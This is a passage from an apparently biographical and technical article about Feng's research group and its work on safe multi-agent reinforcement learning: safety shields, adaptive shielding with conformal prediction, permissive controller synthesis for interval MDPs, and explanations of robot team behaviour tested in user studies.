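1. They write the safety requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The requirement has the form "something bad never happens", and software translates it into an automaton.
2. They describe the environment with a second, coarse automaton, which needs only enough detail to show when the requirement could be violated. For a search-and-rescue mission, they suggest, low-resolution satellite images might be enough.
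3. They combine the automata into a game. One player chooses what the environment does, and the other chooses the joint action, meaning one action for every agent.
4. A solver finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agents can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.

During learning, the shield allows any joint action that keeps the agents inside the winning region. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible, and each agent whose action it changes receives a penalty. The agents still learn for themselves how to reach their goals.

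Take the paper's example of two robots, blue and orange, in a corridor of six squares. Blue is on square 3 and orange on square 4. Each can move left, stay or move right, which gives nine joint actions:

| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue moves left** | safe | safe | safe |
| **Blue stays** | collision | safe | safe |
| **Blue moves right** | collision | collision | safe |

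If blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left, the shield makes orange stay too, and orange receives a penalty of 1. If the robots instead propose to drive toward each other, making both stay would be safe but would change two actions, while reversing one robot so that both move in the same direction would change only one.

The shield can do all this using only the distance between the robots, which has 11 possible values, instead of their 36 pairs of positions. It also needs to check only one step ahead, because these robots can always stop. Robots that take several steps to brake could be in a state where a collision has not happened but is already unavoidable, and the winning region excludes such states as well.

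### One shield or several

A central shield covers every joint action, so it runs into the state explosion problem that Feng's thesis addressed. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on their grid maps.

Their alternative, factored shielding, assigns each shield an area and makes it responsible for whichever agents are there. In the corridor, one shield could cover squares 1 to 3 and another squares 4 to 6. To move from square 4 to square 3, orange must request to leave one shield and join the other. While blue stays on square 3, the shield there rejects the request and orange has to wait. Because of this possible wait, the shield covering square 4 keeps other robots off that square until orange has left.

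The team first tried increasing the penalty for collisions, the usual way of discouraging them. With independent Q-learning, a basic method in which each agent ignores the others, this did not eliminate collisions and made the agents slower to reach their targets. On two of the four maps, a high penalty led agents to stop pursuing their targets.

They then tested shields with CQ-learning, in which agents take account of each other only when they detect a conflict. The table shows averages per evaluation episode for two agents on each map, after 1,000 training episodes. No collisions occurred with either type of shield.

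| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps without a shield | Collisions without a shield | Steps with a central shield | Steps with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 | 0.40 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 | 0.20 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 | 0.90 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 | 0.30 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

The central shield improved the routes on three of the four maps, perhaps because removing unsafe actions made learning more stable. Factored shields were slightly slower on every map because agents sometimes have to wait at a border. The results broadly support ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' conclusion that shields do not compromise the quality of what agents learn, but the MIT map fits less well. There, independent Q-learning with no shield earned an average reward of 77.33 and had no collisions in the evaluation, compared with average rewards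 of 73.94 with the central shield and 37.96 with factored shields.

The strongest results came from training with four agents, a number only factored shields could handle. The team trained the agents for 20,000 episodes on each of two tasks, using MADDPG, a method based on neural networks. Shields eliminated collisions, which had numbered about 207 on one task and 14,419 on the other without them, but the shielded agents earned less reward on the second task. Computing the shields took under two minutes in every experiment, but the researchers had to decide by hand how to divide each map.

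### Shields without communication

These shields must receive every agent's proposed action before any agent moves, and they need access to the state of all the agents they cover. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) object that existing methods make strong assumptions about communication and what agents can observe. Amato had also co-authored the 2021 paper.

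Their solution is to compute a central shield in advance and then split it into one shield per agent. Melcer (2024) explains that each agent gets a set of permitted actions, chosen so that every combination of them is safe. In the corridor, blue could be allowed to move left or stay, and orange to stay or move right. All four combinations are safe, so the robots do not need to communicate. However, they can no longer both move left or both move right, although either would be safe. Despite this restriction, Melcer and colleagues found that agents with separate shields performed comparably to agents with a central one in several tasks.

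Each robot in this example still has to know where the other is. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extended the approach to agents that observe different things.

Removing the need for a model has been harder. If the coarse description of the environment omits a way for robots to collide, a shield computed from it may let that collision happen. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis train a shield without a given model or safety requirement. It significantly reduces safety violations but does not rule them out. *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* (2025) likewise describes complete prevention as possible when a model is available, and making agents as safe as possible without one as ongoing research.

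## Recent work and present research group, 2022 to 2026

Feng became an associate professor with tenure in 2023, as Moriarty reported in *UVA Engineering Celebrates Newly Tenured and Promoted Faculty*. Feng lists senior membership in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (2022) and the Association for Computing Machinery (2023), and a J. Tinsley Oden Visiting Faculty Fellowship from the University of Texas (2024). The Texas talk *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Autonomy* (Feng, 2024) covered planning with human trust, safe planning for robots that cannot see everything, and teams of learning agents.

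Several of Feng's doctoral students have finished. ElSayed-Aly, first author of the 2021 shielding paper, names Feng as adviser on a personal website and completed a dissertation, *Safe Sequential Decision Making in Uncertain Environments*, in 2024. Feng also advised Kayla Boggess, according to the Link Lab's page on Boggess, whose dissertation, *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dates from April 2025. The university's thesis archive lists Feng with both dissertations. It also lists her with Shili Sheng's *Enhancing Safety and Trustworthiness for Autonomous Agents Under Uncertain Effects*, so she probably supervised Sheng too.

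Two other Virginia researchers, Minjae Kwon and Khang Vo Huynh, are first authors of recent papers with her. Huynh is a doctoral student whose website does not list an adviser.

### Shields for conditions that change

The 2021 shields relied on a description of the environment that the researchers wrote before learning began. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement for a single robot. Tyler Ingebrand and Ufuk Topcu, the co-authors from Texas, had earlier developed the prediction method the paper uses.

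In their simulations, gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping changed at the start of every episode, and the robot had to work out the effect from its own movements. Even when the team gave six existing algorithms the new values as input, violations by one of the two simulated robots more than doubled compared with fixed conditions.

The prediction method, called a function encoder, uses a small set of neural networks that the team trained in advance on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Each network takes the robot's state and action, and the predicted next state is a weighted sum of the networks' outputs. Only these weights change while the robot is running. In a simplified example, if one network described motion on ice and another motion on rubber, equal weights would describe a floor somewhere in between. The robot uses least squares, which is quick, to find the weights that best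 fit its recent movements. Its policy (the learned rule for choosing actions) receives the weights as extra inputs.

The shield then works as follows at each step:

1. It checks whether the robot is so far from any hazard that no single action could cause a violation. If so, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, it draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
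3. It scores each action by taking the predicted distance from the nearest hazard, then subtracting the required safe distance and twice a margin for prediction error.
4. It picks at random from the highest-scoring actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the best one available.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. With 100 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the margin is the 99th smallest error. The shield subtracts it twice because the robot may be wrong about both its own position and the hazard's. Suppose the safe distance is 0.2 and the predicted distance is 0.5. A margin of 0.1 gives a score of 0.1, so the action passes. If worse recent predictions raise the margin to 0.2, the score is −0.1 and the action fails.

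Kwon and colleagues also added a penalty during training, always between −1 and 0, that discourages the policy from favouring actions expected to lead to more violations later. Because its range is fixed, this penalty needs less tuning than one that grows with the expected violations.

### What the adaptive shield guarantees

The main theorem shows that the long-run share of time steps with a violation is at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds the margin and ε is the average probability that no action passes the check. This limit counts every step with no passing action as a violation, plus a share δ of the remaining steps. The team set δ to 0.02, so the limit is 2% if some action always passes and 11.8% if no action passes in a tenth of the steps.

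This is much weaker than the 2021 guarantee, which ruled out all violations if the model was correct. Nobody knows ε in advance, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing an ε of zero would require complete knowledge of how the environment behaves. The shield usually checks only one or two steps ahead, so a robot may still reach a state where it can no longer brake in time.

The proof also assumes that the error margin is reliable. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this for data whose order doesn't matter, but each of a robot's positions depends on the one before. The team therefore used an adaptive version, which adjusts the margin as errors come in. It collects errors for the first 100 steps of each episode, and the shield does not apply the margin during those steps.

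The table gives the percentage of time steps with a violation near the end of training, averaged over three runs. RCPO is an existing safe reinforcement learning algorithm. The combined method adds the shield and the training penalty to RCPO. The columns differ in how many candidate actions the shield draws.

| Robot and task | RCPO | Combined, 5 actions | Combined, 10 actions | Combined, 20 actions | Combined, 50 actions |
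|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach a goal | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 2.34 |
| Point, press a button | 1.69 | 2.43 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 1.58 |
| Point, push an object | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Point, follow a circle | 2.47 | 1.38 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Car, reach a goal | 2.23 | 2.12 | 1.84 | 2.51 | 2.65 |
| Car, press a button | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 1.52 |
| Car, push an object | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
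| Car, follow a circle | 1.58 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 1.49 |

These figures support a more cautious conclusion than the consistent reductions in violations that Kwon and colleagues describe. With 50 candidate actions, the combined method had fewer violations than RCPO in seven of the eight tasks but earned less reward in six. With 20 actions, it had fewer violations in only two. The team attributes the lack of a pattern to random sampling and prediction errors. RCPO alone already kept violations below 2% in five tasks, so the theorem's best case is not a demanding target here. However, the comparison favoured the competing algorithms, because the team gave them the true values of gravity, friction and so on, which the combined method had to infer.

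The gains were larger with PPO-Lag, a different base algorithm. On the Point robot's circle task, violations fell from 13.38% to between 2.03% and 4.25%, depending on the number of candidate actions. The training penalty alone reduced them to 2.15%, so the shield seems to have contributed little to that result.

The team also tested the robots with physical values outside the training range and, in most tasks, with two extra hazards. They report that the combined method kept a good balance between reward and safety in these tests. The method lengthened an episode's running time by 5% to 45%. All the tests were in simulation, and the team warns that users may trust the guarantee in conditions its assumptions do not cover.

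### Probabilities known only as ranges

Feng has also continued to work with her Oxford colleagues. In 2022 she, Boggess, Parker and another co-author published a method for computing controllers when people's preferences are uncertain. Two 2024 papers with Sheng as first author dealt with online POMDP planning, in which a robot chooses actions as it goes instead of computing a full strategy in advance. Parker co-authored both, and Kwiatkowska co-authored the second, which used adaptive conformal prediction to plan safely around other moving agents. That year ElSayed-Aly, Parker and Feng also published *Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking*.

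Ordinary probabilistic model checking needs an exact probability for each outcome, which is rarely available for a real robot. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) used ranges instead in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*. Controller synthesis usually returns one action for each state, but their method returns as many as it safely can. The requirement must hold whichever permitted actions the robot takes and whatever the true probabilities are within the ranges.

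In their example, a robot can take a fast action that reaches the goal with probability 0.78, or a medium action that is safer but must succeed twice. Each probability may be off by up to 0.1. If the robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.65, only the fast action is permitted, since its worst case is 0.68. If the requirement is lowered to 0.6, or the possible error to 0.05, both actions are permitted.

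The software treats this as an optimisation problem. The problem has a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, and a number for each state that must not exceed the worst-case probability of reaching the goal from there. The solver maximises the number of permitted actions. To cover the worst case, the first version of the method lists every extreme combination of probabilities within the ranges, and this list can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes an action has. The second version uses linear-programming duality to replace the list with an equivalent set of constraints that grows only in proportion to the number of outcomes.

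The table shows the largest model in each of the four test domains. "Choices kept" is the share of available actions that the method permits, counting only states that offer a choice.

| Model | States | Choices kept | Time, listing extremes | Time, duality | Time, PRISM (one action per state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 640 | 99.33% | 145.4 s | 4.3 s | 0.04 s |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 567 | 97.47% | 2,564.7 s | 4,030.2 s | 0.04 s |
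| Obstacle navigation | 113,036 | 74.14% | 3.2 s | 14.8 s | 468.0 s |
| Warehouse | 11,012 | 99.98% | 0.7 s | 3.0 s | 10.2 s |

Duality was a large improvement for the aircraft model, where it cut the number of constraints from about 2.8 million to 60,163. It was slower on the other three models, whose actions have few outcomes. The obstacle model supports Huynh and colleagues' claim that the method scales to models with hundreds of thousands of states, but almost all of its states offer only one action, so there is little to optimize. The vehicle model has only 567 states but many more choices, and it took over 40 minutes with either version of the method.

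A set of permitted actions is similar to a shield, because a learning agent could choose freely within it. The authors suggest this use but have not yet tested it.

### Explaining what a team of robots will do

A person supervising several robots may also need to know what they are likely to do next. Boggess and Feng had studied this question since 2022 with Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Their first methods assumed one central policy with access to all the information. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extended the work to teams in which each agent acts on what it can see nearby. It appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026. The CAREER grant partly funded it.

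Without a shared clock, it may be impossible to tell which of two agents finished a task first. The method therefore draws a Hasse diagram, which connects two tasks only if their order is certain. Suppose robot 1 does task B, robot 2 does task A and then task C, and robot 4 helps with C. The software adds each robot's tasks in turn, so the diagram has an arrow from A to C, and C is labeled with robots 2 and 4. No path connects B with C, because the robots' records don't show which came first.

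Now suppose the supervisor asks, "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?" The software answers in four steps:

1. It simulates many episodes and makes a diagram for each.
2. It finds C in each diagram and marks every task that has no fixed order relative to C as uncertain. Here, that is B.
3. It compares the points at which robots 2 and 4 complete C with all the others, and finds the shortest logical formula that separates them. It uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying such formulas.
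4. It turns the formula into a sentence, using "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones.

According to the answer, both robots must take part in C, A must be complete, and B may need to be. The first part mostly repeats the question, so the useful information is about A and B. "Must" also seems too strong, since the software only observes what happened in simulations. It would give the same answer if the robots always did A before C without needing to.

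The method can also answer why a team does not do a task under certain conditions, and what it does afterwards. For "when" questions in a search-and-rescue simulation with nine agents and seven tasks, its answers used 11 conditions, compared with 54 for an adapted single-agent method. It did worse in a warehouse with 19 tasks. The agents' timing there was so loose that all 153 conditions were uncertain, and a list of conditions that only may matter would not help a supervisor much.

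### Two studies with users

Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries and the answers separately, recruiting participants through university mailing lists. Everyone used both the new method and the adapted single-agent method, in an order that varied between participants. They answered six questions with each method, earned bonuses for correct answers, and then rated both methods on seven qualities, such as understanding and trustworthiness.

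The first study had 20 participants, with an average age of 22.6. They read summaries of a team's behaviour and answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another. On average, they got 4.25 of 6 questions right with the new method and 3.1 with the other method, a significant difference (t(19) = 4.2). They rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness. The researchers had converted the diagrams into a table of who does what and a list of rules about order, so the study did not test them as drawings.

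The second study had 21 participants, with an average age of 24. They saw a map with four agents and four tasks, read an explanation and predicted what the agents would do. The new explanations led to more correct predictions for all three types of question, with differences of more than two standard deviations (d = 2.16 for "when", 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what"). Participants also rated them higher on all seven qualities and took no longer to answer.

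These effects are very large, probably in part because the competing method did not report uncertain conditions at all. The second study is therefore good evidence that people can use information about uncertainty, but weaker evidence for this particular way of presenting it. A supervisor in a real emergency would also have less time and more to watch.

### From cyber-physical systems to embodied AI

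In *Research Overview*, Feng now describes her subject as "embodied AI systems that perceive, reason, and act in the physical world", while her home page and the biography for her 2024 Texas talk use the term "cyber-physical systems". The applications are much the same as before, including automated driving, healthcare and robotics, so the new term mainly reflects how much of the software in these systems now learns.

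She has also put more emphasis on safety during operation. Feng writes in the overview that safety must be "assured continuously rather than verified once at design time", because conditions change and a system may meet people and other agents its designers did not expect. Her program still includes design-time verification, the subject of her thesis, along with work such as the adaptive shield, which acts as the robot moves.

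Feng also wants systems to use explanations and measurements of trust as "runtime control signals", so that a machine would adapt its behaviour to what the people around it understand and expect. The 2021 route planner did this for trust. The explanations in the AAAI paper do not yet affect what the robots do, and Boggess and colleagues leave interactive use to future work.

Feng warns on her home page, in the context of AI in vehicles, medical devices and cities, that "many AI systems lack safety guarantees and can lead to catastrophic failures". In 2025 she, Kraus and the legal scholar Bryan Choi also published a paper on foreseeable harm.

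Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, lists Feng among the researchers in its Science of Trustworthy AI program, and she names it as a sponsor. The program supports technical work on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier AI systems, according to UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. Her Schmidt Sciences profile describes her research on embodied AI in general terms and does not name a specific project. In February 2025, Feng and her co-authors released a preliminary study of how much people trust planners that use large language models.
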